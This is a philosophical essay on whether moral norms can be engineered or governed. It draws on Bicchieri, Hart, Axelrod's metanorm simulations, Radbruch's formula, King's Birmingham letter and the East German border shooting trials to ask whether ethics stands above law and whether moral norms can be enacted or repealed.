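# Can Moral Norms Be Engineered or Governed? Ethics as a Higher-Order Regulator and the Problem of Changing Values

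## Norms, values and rules about rules

Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, describe norms as a community's rules, written or unwritten, about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. People also use norms to criticise one another's conduct. Table manners, the tax code and the duty to keep a promise are all norms in this sense. Ethics has an odd place among them because people use moral standards to judge the other rules. They call a valid law unjust or an old custom cruel, and they expect that judgment to count. Ethics can therefore look like a law above the law. Whether it is one has long been disputed, as has whether anyone could deliberately rewrite it the way a parliament rewrites a statute.

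Smoking in restaurants shows how the kinds of norm overlap. For much of the twentieth century, diners in most countries could smoke at the table, and the only rule was one of manners, such as asking the others first. Some people came to object on moral grounds, because the smoke harmed waiters and diners who had not agreed to breathe it. Later, many legislatures banned the practice. A smoker who steps outside today may want to avoid a fine or stares, or she may think it wrong to make other people breathe her smoke, and an observer could not tell which.

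Legal norms have an official source and formal penalties, while social norms have neither. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, some social norms go unenforced, and people enforce others informally, by means ranging from gossip to ostracism. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) point out in *Social rules for agent systems* that moral norms rest on a person's values, so someone can judge her neighbours by a moral norm that nobody around her shares. *Social rules for agent systems* compares these kinds of norm in order to model them in computer simulations, and describes how one kind can become another. In the Netherlands it was once normal for women to stay at home without a paid job. Over time people came to see this as right as well as normal, and the social norm became a moral one. It has since given way, and both parents now often work part-time.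 When a norm goes on to become law, its wording tends to grow more abstract, because legislators want it to cover many situations. These shifts are gradual, and one behaviour can fall under several kinds of norm at once.

A value is something people hold to be good or important, such as health, liberty or hospitality. Norms may serve values, and people judge norms by them, but either can change without the other. Diners presumably cared about their health as much before the smoking bans as after. Their belief about the effect of other people's smoke changed first, and then the rule did. A norm can also outlive the value behind it, as when people keep up an old custom only out of nostalgia. In the Dutch case it is harder to say what changed, because the groups who fought over women's work, some of them religious, valued different things from the start.

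### What makes a norm social

Bicchieri defines a social norm more exactly than ordinary usage does. A behavioural rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it there provided that they hold two expectations. A person's empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule, and the normative expectation is that enough others think the person ought to follow it too. The situation must be one in which people's interests partly clash and partly coincide. Where everyone mainly wants to do as the others do, as with the side of the pavement to walk on, Bicchieri speaks of a convention instead. For some people the two expectations are enough, because they find the normative one reasonable, while others conform only if they also believe that someone might punish or reward them.

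On Bicchieri's account, a social norm can exist even if nobody obeys it. It exists when enough people are willing to follow it under those conditions, and it is in force when enough of them believe that the conditions hold, each judging by her own idea of how many people are enough. Bicchieri illustrates this with the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night and hunted in secret. Neighbours who saw a leaking roof would offer help and so create a debt, and those who met a hunter could claim a share. Nobody was seen to reciprocate, but the secrecy makes little sense unless a norm of reciprocity existed and people were avoiding it.

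A small game shows what the conditional preference does. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Bicchieri uses, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator nothing. A player who cares only about these sums does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the four outcomes differently:

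mutual cooperation > mutual defection > defecting alone > cooperating alone

Two such people each do best by matching what the other does, whether that is cooperating or defecting. The dilemma has become a coordination game with two stable outcomes. People with identical preferences can therefore follow the norm or not, depending only on what they expect of each other, and a norm can collapse even if nobody's preferences or values change.

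Conversely, a norm can persist even though most people dislike it. Bicchieri suggests that many Muslim women may find the veil unpleasant and may not believe that women ought to wear it. Each of them will still wear it if she thinks others expect her to, and she may take other women's veils as proof that everyone but her believes in wearing it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

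Bicchieri offers her definition as a rational reconstruction and does not claim that people go through these steps in their heads. The definition must be judged by its predictions, above all that behaviour will change when expectations do. By contrast, Bendor and Swistak, in *The Evolution of Norms*, count a rule as a norm only if sanctions back it, and they reserve "social norm" for rules under which third parties, people whom the breach did not hurt, punish the offender. On Bicchieri's account, sanctions matter to only some followers.

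Bicchieri's account also yields a test for moral norms. Suppose everyone else smoked and nobody minded. If the smoker would then light up, she was following a social norm. If she would still refuse because the waiter has to breathe the smoke, her reason does not depend on what others do, and Bicchieri takes this unconditional commitment to be the mark of a moral norm. She herself raises the objection that people who live amid daily violence may resist it at first but eventually commit it, and that the testimony of concentration-camp survivors shows how far principles can give way. She replies that commitments do falter, but that in normal conditions other people's obedience is still not a reason to obey a moral rule. The test therefore concerns a person's reasons for obeying rather than her ability to keep obeying under pressure. Bicchieri accepts the surprising consequence that norms of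 fairness in dividing goods are social norms, because their worth depends on general compliance.

### Accepted and critical morality

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, sorted rules by the social pressure behind them. Breaches of etiquette bring reminders and mild reproof. A rule imposes an obligation when people insist on conformity and put great pressure on those who stray. People tend to class such a rule as part of the group's morality if the pressure works mainly through shame, guilt and remorse, and as an early form of law if physical sanctions are usual.

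A society's accepted morality consists of the moral rules its members actually share. In a later chapter, *Justice and Morality*, Hart identified four features of these rules. People regard them as highly important. Nobody can repeal them by decree. A person who could not help breaking them is always excused, whereas some laws punish even people who were careful but unlucky. Those who defend the rules appeal first to respect for the rules themselves ("that would be a lie") and only secondarily to fear.

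None of these marks guarantees that the rules are good. In Hart's example, accepted morality may make it a widow's duty to throw herself on her husband's funeral pyre. Some moralists would call a rule moral only if it could survive rational criticism in terms of human interests. Hart rejected this restriction because people who live by a cruel or superstitious rule feel bound by it in the same way as by a sensible one, and a definition that separated the two would misdescribe their lives.

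Critical morality is the set of moral principles people use to judge a society's laws, customs and accepted morality. A reformer who condemns widow-burning where everyone else approves of it appeals to principles other than the locally accepted ones. Hart found two assumptions in this kind of criticism. The first is that social arrangements should not rest on beliefs that can be shown to be false. The second is that morality should protect at least everyone who is able and willing to observe its restrictions, so a society may not exclude a slave class from that protection. Critics who share these assumptions can still disagree, as when one attacks a law in the name of liberty and another defends it in the name of equality, and Hart allowed that such differences may prove irreconcilable.

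His accepted morality differs from Bicchieri's moral norms. Keeping promises and dealing fairly belong to the accepted morality of nearly any society, because people press hard for them and feel guilty when they fail. Yet many people would stop dealing fairly if nobody around them did. The accepted morality of a real society therefore probably includes both rules that people would follow even if others didn't and rules that they follow only when others do. Trying to change it by changing expectations should work better on the second kind.

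### Primary rules, secondary rules and metanorms

Some norms are about other norms. Hart explains them by starting with an imagined society that has no legislature, courts or officials and lives by what he called primary rules, which require people to do things or refrain from them. Small groups bound by kinship and common belief can live this way, but any larger or less stable society runs into three defects. First, the rules are uncertain, because no text or person can settle a disagreement about what they are. Second, they are static. A new rule can only develop gradually, as a habit becomes a duty, and an old one can only fade, as people first tolerate breaches and then stop noticing them. Third, the social pressure that maintains the rules is inefficient, because disputes over whether someone broke a rule may go on indefinitely and punishment is left to whoever chooses to inflict it.

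Each defect is remedied by a secondary rule, which is a rule about the primary rules. People use a rule of recognition to identify the group's valid rules. It may be as simple as an inscription on a public monument, but people must also accept the inscription as the proper way to settle doubts. A rule of change empowers some person or body to introduce new primary rules and abolish old ones. A rule of adjudication empowers someone to decide with authority whether a rule has been broken. Hart saw law as the union of primary and secondary rules.

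The ban on smoking in the restaurant is a primary rule. The waiter can find out whether it is law by checking whether the legislature enacted it. The legislature can lift it next year, and a court can decide whether the covered terrace counts as indoors. Manners have no such test, legislature or court, so if the diners disagree about whether smoking on the terrace is rude, no one has the authority to settle the question.

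Morality has at least a limited form of such powers. Hart remarked that promising rests on an elementary power-conferring rule. By saying certain words, a person creates a new obligation for herself, and the person she promised can usually release her from it. But a promise changes only what particular people owe each other, not the general rule about promises.

A norm can also govern enforcement, even without officials. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this in 1986 with two simulations, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) later rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents take turns to cooperate or defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Each agent has a boldness, which is how much risk of detection it will accept, and a vengefulness,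 which is its probability of punishing. After every four rounds, high scorers leave extra copies, low scorers disappear, and a few random mutations occur.

In this first version, the norm against defection nearly always breaks down. Everyone gains from punishment, but only the punisher loses by carrying it out. Agents that leave punishment to others therefore do better, vengefulness declines, and boldness becomes advantageous. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who saw a defection and let it pass. The punished agent again loses 9 and the punisher 2. In the restaurant, this would mean glaring at the diner who failed to glare at the smoker. The norm took hold in all five runs of the new version, each lasting 100 generations.

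Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations their results matched his, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed. Its success undermined it, because when almost no agents are bold, the few remaining defections are hard to see, and an agent that fails to punish one is rarely caught. Agents then lose little by forgiving, so forgiveness spreads until boldness is again an advantage. The norm also depended on very large penalties. An agent could in principle lose 3,078 points in a single round for not punishing, against a possible gain of 3 from defecting. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for not punishing and the points lost by imposing it to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly. Raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs, because frequent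 offences kept agents punishing. All these results depend on Axelrod's assumption that an agent is exactly as ready to punish those who fail to punish as it is to punish offenders. Although the simulations cannot show how real communities behave, they do show that a metanorm can sustain a norm for a long time without any authority behind it, and that this support is fragile.

Metanorms and secondary rules are both higher-order norms, or norms about norms, but a metanorm only adds another duty. It gives nobody the power to declare what the rules are or to replace one with another, so a community whose only higher-order norms were metanorms would still have Hart's problems of uncertainty and slow change.

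The idea of ethics as a higher-order norm raises three questions that people easily confuse. One is whether ethics stands above law and custom or is one set of standards among several. This is partly a question about what norms are. Plunkett and Shapiro (2017), in *Law, Morality, and Everything Else*, separate such questions from ethical ones, because explaining how moral or legal thought fits into reality is a different task from deciding what is permissible. Their legal example is the dispute over whether what the law is depends on social facts alone or also on moral facts.

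Whether anyone can change moral norms on purpose is largely an empirical question. Bicchieri mentions beach posters asking sailors in Italy not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals refer to "our" environment. An experiment could test whether the pronoun affects how much people litter.

The last question is whether it is morally permissible for anyone to deliberately change moral norms. This is a moral question, so no experiment on posters will settle it. Anyone who answers it must rely on moral standards, possibly including the ones that someone proposes to change.

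## Ethics as a law above the law

Ethics can be seen as a law above the law because people can judge a law or custom to be wrong, even when the law is valid and nearly everyone follows the custom. On this view, the standard they judge by is neither a law nor a custom, so it stands above both. Since law and custom govern what people do, ethics regulates behaviour through them. Ethics in this sense could be called a metalaw, although the word has no settled use in ethics.

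The first two steps hold up well. Critics of racial segregation in the United States could sometimes appeal to law as well as morality, because the Constitution promises equal protection. But when the Supreme Court upheld "separate but equal" in 1896, they did not conclude that segregation had become just. They were evidently judging it by a standard other than the courts' reading of the law or Southern custom.

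The step from judging law by ethics to placing ethics above law is weaker. When a court convicts a man who killed his sister for the family's honour, it judges a moral code by the law. An economist may judge the same law by its cost. If every standard stood above whatever people judged by it, law and morality would each stand above the other. Defending this step requires a further claim that moral judgment has some special authority, for example that it overrides other considerations when someone decides what to do.

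People can use a moral standard to judge law without that standard controlling anything, so the conclusion about regulation needs further support. Ethics regulates behaviour through law only if the people who make, enforce or obey the law apply moral standards and act on the result. They often do. Hart, in *Laws and Morals* (1961), another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, thought it beyond serious dispute that accepted morality and the arguments of individual moral critics had always influenced the development of law. He also observed that legal systems have lasted a long time while denying some of their subjects basic protections. How far ethics regulates behaviour therefore depends on who applies it and what power they have, which none of the earlier steps addresses.

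The claim that ethics is above the law also depends on what "above" means. Some writers mean that a rule must pass a moral test to be law at all. Others mean, more modestly, that people may criticise any law on moral grounds, though the criticism leaves the law valid. "Above" can also mean that a person looks to morality for guidance when she has to act and the law is unjust or does not cover her case.

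### A moral test for valid law

Natural law theorists traditionally hold that people can use reason to discover certain principles of conduct, and that man-made law is valid only if it conforms to them. Legal positivists deny that laws necessarily satisfy any moral demand, though they accept that many do.

The German jurist Gustav Radbruch gave the moral test its best-known modern form just after the fall of the Nazi regime. *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (Radbruch, 1946) blamed the positivist maxim "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenceless against statutes that were themselves criminal. Radbruch still gave enacted law considerable weight, arguing that any statute is better than none because it creates legal certainty. Justice itself, he argued, requires judges to apply the law consistently, so when a statute is unjust, two demands of justice conflict.

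His solution, now called Radbruch's formula, has two parts. An unjust statute remains valid unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. But if the lawmakers deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch took to be the core of justice, what they issued was never law. He admitted that he could not say more exactly where the intolerable begins. He thought the test of betrayed equality much clearer, and he denied that Nazi enactments were law when they treated some human beings as subhuman or threatened the same punishment, often death, for the slightest and the gravest offences.

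Radbruch applied his ideas to several post-war prosecutions. A justice department clerk named Puttfarken had informed on a merchant, Göttig, for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court condemned Göttig to death. After the war, a court in Thuringia sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that Göttig's judges were murderers. Radbruch agreed that Puttfarken was guilty if he had wanted Göttig dead and had used the court as his instrument. He found the judges' case harder because they could be guilty only if they had perverted the law on purpose, and he wondered whether men trained to recognise only enacted law could have had that intention. He also considered an executioner's assistant who had taken part in 931 executions in under a year. He saw no ground for punishing the man under the German Criminal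 Code, since an executioner has no duty to check whether a sentence is lawful.

For Radbruch, deciding that a statute was not law did not settle who deserved punishment. He saw how dangerous such decisions were to legal certainty, so he wanted to reserve them for a higher court or the legislature rather than leave them to every judge. Even in his theory, then, morality overrides a statute in practice only after an institution with legal authority rules that it does.

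Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, later defended the core of Radbruch's formula, roughly the claim that extreme injustice is not law, as part of a true account of what law is. García Figueroa (2011), in *Law, Metaphysics and Nature*, doubts that law has an essence to discover, because law is a cultural product and people know its norms only through interpretations that change. He would choose between concepts of law by their usefulness. He also points out that Alexy and other recent opponents of positivism draw on the legal systems of constitutional states, which have already written moral principles into their law. Such states are poor evidence for a claim about every legal system, especially since the formula is needed only for the statutes of dictatorships.

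### Valid but too evil to obey

Hart preferred to say that an evil statute is law, but too evil to apply or obey. Like García Figueroa, he thought people should choose the concept of law that serves them best, both in studying law and in deciding what to do. He saw no benefit in studying law with a concept that excludes evil rules. A historian of Nazi Germany would have to leave its evil statutes to another discipline, even though officials made and enforced them in the same way as the others.

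The practical disagreement between Hart and Radbruch was about psychology. Radbruch believed that lawyers would have resisted the Nazis better if they had learned that evil statutes are not law. Hart doubted this. He thought that people who are used to the idea that a law can be wicked are more likely to remember that legal validity never settles whether they should obey, and that remembering this keeps them alert to the abuse of power. Radbruch could point to twelve years in which German jurists had failed to resist, but neither man could compare lawyers trained in the two views.

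Hart's better argument is that an evil law raises several moral questions, which may have different answers. Someone may ask whether to obey it, or whether to accept the punishment for disobeying, as Socrates did. After the regime falls, a court may ask whether to punish people who did evil things that the law of the time permitted. Punishing them would violate the moral principle that a state should punish only what was already an offence when the person did it. Hart allowed that a state might have to sacrifice this principle to avoid something worse, but he wanted it to do so openly, through a "frankly retrospective law" (quoted in Gross, 2021). If a court instead declares the old statute void, it can present the punishment as an ordinary one, which hides the fact that the principle was sacrificed.

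Hart's example was a woman who had denounced her husband for breaking a Nazi statute, and whom a post-war court convicted of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. Hart at first believed that the court had held the statute void, but he accepted a correction in a note to *Laws and Morals*. The court had agreed that a statute might in theory be void for violating natural law, but it found that this one was not. It convicted the woman because she had no duty to inform, acted from purely personal motives and must have realised that her act offended the conscience of decent people. Gross still repeats the uncorrected version, in which the court condemned the Nazi laws themselves. Hart's argument still holds as a hypothetical, but the real court convicted her on grounds that neither he nor Radbruch needed to defend.

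Hart's charge that a moral test of validity oversimplifies does not fit Radbruch very well, because Radbruch considered the informer, the judges and the executioner separately. Hart's worry that such a test disguises a difficult moral choice is harder to answer.

*Morality, Law and Conflicting Reasons for Action* (Cane, 2012) explains how morality can be above the law even if moral criticism leaves the law valid. People use morality in their reasoning as a source of ultimate standards for assessing conduct, so law is always open to moral assessment, and moral reasons outweigh legal ones when they conflict. This gives morality the special authority that the original argument lacked, but perhaps only by definition. Cane notes that some philosophers define moral reasons as the reasons that prevail once a person has considered everything. On that definition, morality overrides law whatever either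 of them contains, so people cannot use its supremacy to decide what to do.

Law still matters to moral reasoning even though ethics ranks above it. Driving on the left is neither moral nor immoral in itself, but once a legislature has chosen the left, drivers have a moral reason to keep to it. In cases like this, people need to know the law to work out their moral duties.

### King in Birmingham jail

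*Is There a "Higher Law"?* (Rosati, 2009) examines Martin Luther King Jr.'s *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which answered critics of the protests against segregation. King argued that people have a moral responsibility to obey just laws and an equally moral one to disobey unjust laws. He defined a just law as one that agrees with the moral law or the law of God. He also gave a test that requires no theology, by which a law is just if it uplifts human personality and unjust if it degrades it, as the segregation statutes did.

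King quoted Augustine's claim that an unjust law is no law at all, which sounds like Radbruch's view. Rosati finds King wavering between natural law and positivism, because he also spoke of unjust laws as laws. Augustine's words may only mean that an unjust law has no rightful claim to obedience, and many positivists would agree with that. King's instructions to protesters fit this milder reading. He told them to break the law openly and lovingly and accept the penalty, and he believed that someone who did so to arouse the community's conscience showed the highest respect for law. Accepting a penalty out of respect for law would be odd if the statute imposing it had no legal standing.

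Morality can also guide people where the law leaves them free. The woman in Hart's example had no legal duty to report her husband, so she could not say that the law had required her to do it. Judges may face a similar gap when existing rules do not decide a case. Positivists say that there is then no law left to apply and the judge may turn to morality, whereas natural law theorists think the judge is still finding the law.

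A moral guide of this kind has no officials behind it, and each person must work out what it requires. Rosati remarks that even if there is a true morality, nobody can always be sure of understanding it correctly. King knew that segregationists defied the law too. He distinguished his position partly by protesting openly and being willing to go to jail. Those actions show sincerity, but a sincere person may be wrong about which laws are unjust.

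### The shootings at the East German border

After 1990 the courts of reunified Germany had to judge people who had killed, or ordered others to kill, at the border of the German Democratic Republic (GDR). Moens reports in *The German Border Guard Cases* that most of the guards charged relied on GDR law, and in particular on their orders. The courts also tried the GDR's leaders. The fullest account of how the courts applied the law to them is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). Fritz Streletz had been deputy defence minister, Heinz Kessler defence minister and Egon Krenz the last leader of the ruling party.

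Before the GDR built the Berlin Wall in 1961, about two and a half million people had left it for West Germany. West German prosecutors later counted 264 deaths at the border, and one private working group counted 938. Under the State Borders Act of 1982, guards could shoot to prevent what appeared to be a serious crime, but had to preserve life where possible. Their orders, however, were to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them and to protect the border at all costs. After one killing in 1987, the guards who had fired received medals, a few days' leave and a bonus of 300 marks. Guards on duty when someone got across could expect an investigation by the military prosecutor.

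The defendants argued that GDR law had justified the shootings. The German courts rejected this defence, but on different grounds. The Berlin Regional Court held that the state practice "flagrantly and intolerably" violated elementary justice and internationally protected human rights. The Federal Court of Justice agreed that the violation was flagrant, and added that a correct reading of the Borders Act would have ruled out the defence even at the time. The Act itself, the GDR's constitution and its treaty obligations all set limits that excluded it. The court used Radbruch's formula but found his criteria imprecise, so it supplemented them with the human rights covenants, which gave judges more definite criteria.

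In 1996 the Federal Constitutional Court had to reconcile this with the German constitution's ban on retroactive punishment, which it called absolute. It reasoned that the ban protects people's trust in criminal statutes, which is justified because a democratic legislature bound by fundamental rights has passed them. Where a state had outlawed killing while encouraging its officials to kill, the trust had no such basis and objective justice took precedence. The GDR's own criminal code already made intentional killing a crime, so the judges needed Radbruch's formula only to reject the state's excuse for it. They then imposed sentences under West German law because it was milder.

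Streletz, Kessler and Krenz argued before the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had not been offences when they committed them, and that their convictions therefore breached Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. All seventeen judges rejected the complaint. They asked whether the acts had been offences under the law of the time, and whether that law was accessible and its consequences foreseeable. They expressly declined to choose between the German courts' approaches, and did not adopt Radbruch's formula.

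The court found the offence mainly in the GDR's own texts. The constitution protected the dignity and liberty of the person, and the firearms laws required guards to preserve life. Under the criminal code, no one who violated human rights could plead that they had followed a statute or an order. The secret orders had made these protections ineffective, and the court refused to regard such a practice as "law" within the meaning of Article 7. The leaders had themselves created the gap between legislation and practice, so they could hardly claim that it made the offence unforeseeable. The court added a separate ground in international law. The GDR had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1974, and human rights instruments gave the right to life the highest rank. Judge Loucaides agreed with the result but objected that his colleagues had relied on the GDR's code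 to establish individual guilt. He would have relied on crimes against humanity, for which international law holds individuals directly responsible.

The court's reading of GDR law is partly open to doubt. The court stated that none of the escapes was a serious crime under the criminal code. But the code counted crossings committed jointly with others as serious, and in two of the incidents a pair of men had tried to climb the Wall together. Hart's theory also gives the defendants an argument. If a legal system's ultimate criteria are those its officials accept in practice, it matters that no GDR official ever prosecuted a guard for shooting. The court answered that people cannot justify their conduct by showing that it was their usual practice. That is a good reason for refusing to excuse the leaders, but it does not show what GDR officials treated as law.

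The cases therefore support the moral test of validity less than its defenders might hope. German courts did use Radbruch's formula to reject a defence. But no court had to decide what would follow if the GDR had openly enacted a statute ordering guards to kill unarmed people and repealed all conflicting law. Radbruch would have denied that such a statute was law, while Hart would have accepted that it was and asked parliament for an openly retroactive statute.

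The leaders' seniority counted heavily against them, while an ordinary guard had written none of the orders. The European Court of Human Rights nonetheless upheld a former guard's conviction in *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), a separate judgment issued the same day. On paper, the GDR's code excused a soldier who followed orders unless they manifestly violated international law or a criminal statute, and it protected him if he refused an order that did. A guard who saw a young man on a ladder had a moral reason not to shoot, whichever theory of legal validity is right, and he could have acted on it, at some risk to himself, without knowing anything about Radbruch.

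The moral standard did not stop the shootings. In 1984 Sir Vincent Evans, the British member of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, described the killing of people at the frontier as summary execution. The GDR removed its mines and automatic guns at about that time, but the guards' orders stayed the same until November 1989. It also avoided criticism from another UN body, which could speak of a consistent pattern of violations only if at least fifty people had complained, by letting some complainants emigrate until the number fell below fifty. People inside and outside the country judged the border regime by a standard above its law for nearly thirty years, but the trials began only after the government had lost power.

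### What judges the moral standard?

If a law needs a higher standard to show that it is just, that standard seems to need a higher one too. Either the series never ends, or it stops at a standard that has no justification.

Chains of legal validity also end. A by-law is valid under a statute, and the statute under a constitution, but the rule of recognition at the end of the chain rests only on people's acceptance of it. A defender of ethics as metalaw cannot rest ethics on acceptance in the same way. Communities have accepted widow-burning and slavery, so acceptance does not prove that a standard is fit to judge others.

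Believers may say that the series ends with God. Rosati uses a problem from Plato's *Euthyphro* to explain why most moral philosophers disagree. If torturing infants is wrong only because God disapproves of it, it would have been permissible had God's whims been different. If God would never approve of it because God is good, there is a standard of goodness that God meets but did not make. Judge Morse of the Michigan Supreme Court also tested a supposed divine law by a moral standard in 1890, when the court ruled that a state law forbade racial separation in public places. He wrote that he would have little respect or love for the Deity if he could believe that God had designed skin colour as a badge of inferiority.

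Moral realists can say that the series ends with moral truths that, much like the truths of logic, depend on nobody's decision. Anti-realists reject such truths, but think people could go on debating morality and acting on it much as before. Neither answer gives a critic of the law a way to prove her standard to someone who rejects it.

A more modest reply is that people test moral standards by other moral standards. Someone who believes that promises must always be kept may revise that belief when keeping one would cost a life, and she may later revise her view of the exception. She can do this within morality, without appealing to a level above it. This is compatible with Cane's claim that moral standards are ultimate, since whether a moral standard is right is itself a moral question. The regress therefore does not show that moral criticism of law is baseless, though it does count against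 picturing ethics as a kind of law, with a highest rule and someone entitled to declare it.

### Luhmann on morality in a specialised society

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that morality does not govern the rest of society. In his view, modern society consists of specialised systems such as law, the economy, science and politics, each of which works with its own distinction. Law distinguishes legal from illegal, science distinguishes true from false, and the economy distinguishes payment from non-payment. Moral communication occurs throughout society and concerns whether people deserve esteem or contempt, but none of these systems can use that judgment directly. A judge who despises a landlord may still have to enforce the lease, and a theorem is true regardless of its author's character.

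Luhmann also thought that moralising tends to inflame conflict. A person who calls an opponent contemptible stakes her self-respect on being right, which makes it hard for either to back down. He concluded that warning people against morality was perhaps the most urgent task of ethics.

Moral standards do enter the law, which counts against the claim about steering. Rosati cites examples from the legal philosopher Michael Moore: the constitutional promise of equal protection, the duty in accident law to behave reasonably, and the instruction to award custody according to a child's best interests. Luhmann could reply that lawmakers chose to include these standards and that judges apply them by legal methods. The border cases partly support him. To convict Krenz, the German courts needed an article of the GDR's code, not just the wickedness of the killings, and they expressed Radbruch's idea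 of intolerable injustice through treaty provisions. Yet the injustice was among their reasons for refusing a defence that might otherwise have succeeded, so moral judgment influenced the outcome through the law's own procedures, though this falls well short of steering.

The warning that moralising causes conflict is partly a prediction, and it will be right about some disputes and wrong about others. It also assumes that peace is worth having, and perhaps worth more than what the moralisers want. King would not have accepted that ranking in Birmingham, because he expected the protests to cause tension and thought a community that tolerated segregation needed that tension.

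## Whether a moral norm can be enacted or repealed

In July 1964 the United States outlawed racial segregation in restaurants and hotels. Congress could not sensibly have added a section making segregation immoral from the same date. King and his supporters would have found such a section absurd, because they believed segregation had always been wrong. Segregationists would have kept their moral views until something other than the section changed their minds.

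Hart argued in *Justice and Morality* that the very idea of repealing a moral norm by statute is mistaken, whatever the limits on Congress's powers. An official can announce that an act will be a criminal offence from 1 January 1960 and cite a statute as proof. If the official announced that the act would no longer be immoral from tomorrow, and cited a statute as proof, the claim would sound paradoxical or nonsensical. Hart attributed the difference to the part morality plays in people's lives, which he thought inconsistent with regarding moral standards as things anyone can create or abolish by a deliberate act.

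For Hart, the claim that nobody can repeal a moral rule is about what "moral" means. He contrasted it with the claim that human beings cannot alter the climate, which depends on the facts and is now known to be false. He also distinguished it from two similar legal situations. A constitution may protect some laws from the legislature, but an amendment can remove the protection. International law has no legislature, but people may see this as a defect and try to remedy it. Hart did not regard morality's lack of a legislature as a defect of this kind, because he found the idea of a body competent to make and change morals "repugnant to the whole notion of morality".

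He admitted that traditions are also immune from decree. In a story he thought might be apocryphal, the headmaster of a new English public school announced that from the next term it would be a tradition for senior boys to wear a certain dress. The story is funny because a practice becomes a tradition only when people keep it up over time. Immunity from decree alone therefore does not distinguish morality from other social norms.

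Hart thought that law can influence morality. A clear and valid statute undoubtedly changes the law, but whether it also changes morality or tradition is a matter of cause and effect, and it may never do so. Punishing people for celebrating Guy Fawkes night may end the tradition, and conscripting certain classes may start a tradition of military service that outlasts the statute. Laws that set standards of honesty and humanity may eventually raise the accepted morality. Laws against a practice that people think obligatory may weaken their sense that it matters, though Hart added that such laws very often fail to do so.

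His argument is strongest for critical morality. A person who calls segregation wrong can point to what it does to people, and an act of Congress declaring it right would not refute her. Accepted morality, however, is a fact about a society, so the statement that people in a certain village will no longer think gambling wrong from tomorrow is a meaningful prediction, though usually a false one. It might come true if the villagers let their leader settle every moral question. When he announced the change, they would stop blaming gamblers, and gamblers would stop feeling guilty.

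Hart could reply that these villagers think their leader perceives what is right, not that he makes it so. This is probably true of many religious communities. But if the villagers did believe that his word made things right, their rules would still have the importance and the backing of guilt that Hart looked for in accepted morality. He could refuse to call the rules moral only by defining morality as immune to decree, and we would learn little from that definition about whether a leader could rewrite the rules by which people blame one another. Cane also cites Elizabeth Anscombe's argument that the concept of morality makes sense only within a religious framework, and some versions of that framework include a divine lawgiver.

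### Promises and the rule of the road

Cane denies that morality clearly differs from law in being immune to deliberate change. One reason for doubt is that people can create moral duties at will by making promises. If a woman promises to feed her neighbour's cat on Friday, it becomes wrong for her to spend that day at the seaside.

The usual reply is that she has changed only her own duties, not the general rule about promises. Cane cites the philosopher Conrad Johnson, who accepts this distinction but thinks it applies to law as well. In Johnson's view, nobody can deliberately change the basic principle of keeping promises in either law or morality, but people can change specific rules and obligations in both.

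Johnson seems to underestimate legislatures. In 1974 New Zealand replaced the right to sue for most personal injuries with a public compensation scheme. The principle that a careless person owes damages to those she hurts was about as basic to its law as the enforcement of contracts, yet parliament removed it for these injuries. A driver who broke a cyclist's leg through carelessness no longer faced a claim for damages, but she still had a moral duty to help and to apologise. To that extent Hart's contrast holds. A supreme legislature can repeal even a fundamental legal principle, however unwisely, but no one has a comparable power over the moral principle behind it.

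Traffic rules are a harder case, because an enactment seems to change what is morally wrong. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The day before, a Swede could truthfully have said, "From tomorrow it will be wrong to drive on the left," and cited the enactment in support. Hart called sentences very like this one paradoxical.

Schaus (2015), in *How to Think About Law as Morality*, explains that such changes come about because legal and political institutions affect traffic patterns, which in turn affect people's moral obligations. An adult may teach a child to look right first where cars keep to the left, because the nearest cars come from that side. The same lesson could kill the child where cars keep to the right. A Swedish mother who kept teaching it after Sweden switched to driving on the right would have done wrong, even though no traffic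 law needed to mention what parents teach.

On this explanation, the deeper principle that people should not endanger others stayed the same, and the law changed only the facts to which Swedes had to apply that principle. If parliament had passed the law and everyone had ignored it, driving on the right would have been legally required but dangerous, and so in most circumstances morally wrong. The law could change what drivers morally ought to do only if other drivers obeyed it, or could be expected to. Hart likewise said that statutes in general are certain to have a legal effect but not a moral one.

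Gardner (2010), in *Law and Morality*, agrees that law is made by someone and morality is not, but he argues that a legal norm becomes part of morality when it is morally justified. He denies that such norms merely repeat what morality already requires, because morality has gaps. It has no answer to some questions, such as which side of the road to use. It may also contain conflicts that it cannot resolve, as when killing one innocent person would prevent the killing of two, and some of its concepts are indeterminate. Sometimes the best solution is whichever one people can agree on, and law can supply it.

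The legal scholar Tony Honoré had argued for this kind of dependence in *The Dependence of Morality on Law* (1993), an article that both Gardner and Cane cite. For example, a person who accepts that she ought to pay her share towards public hospitals cannot work out from that principle alone what she owes this year. Tax law sets the amount, and if she pays less, she wrongs her fellow citizens in a way that nobody could have specified before the law existed.

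Hart believed that morality logically could not contain arbitrary choices, such as the choice between left and right. Cane answers that morality permits some conduct without requiring it, so several courses of action may be equally good and the choice among them arbitrary.

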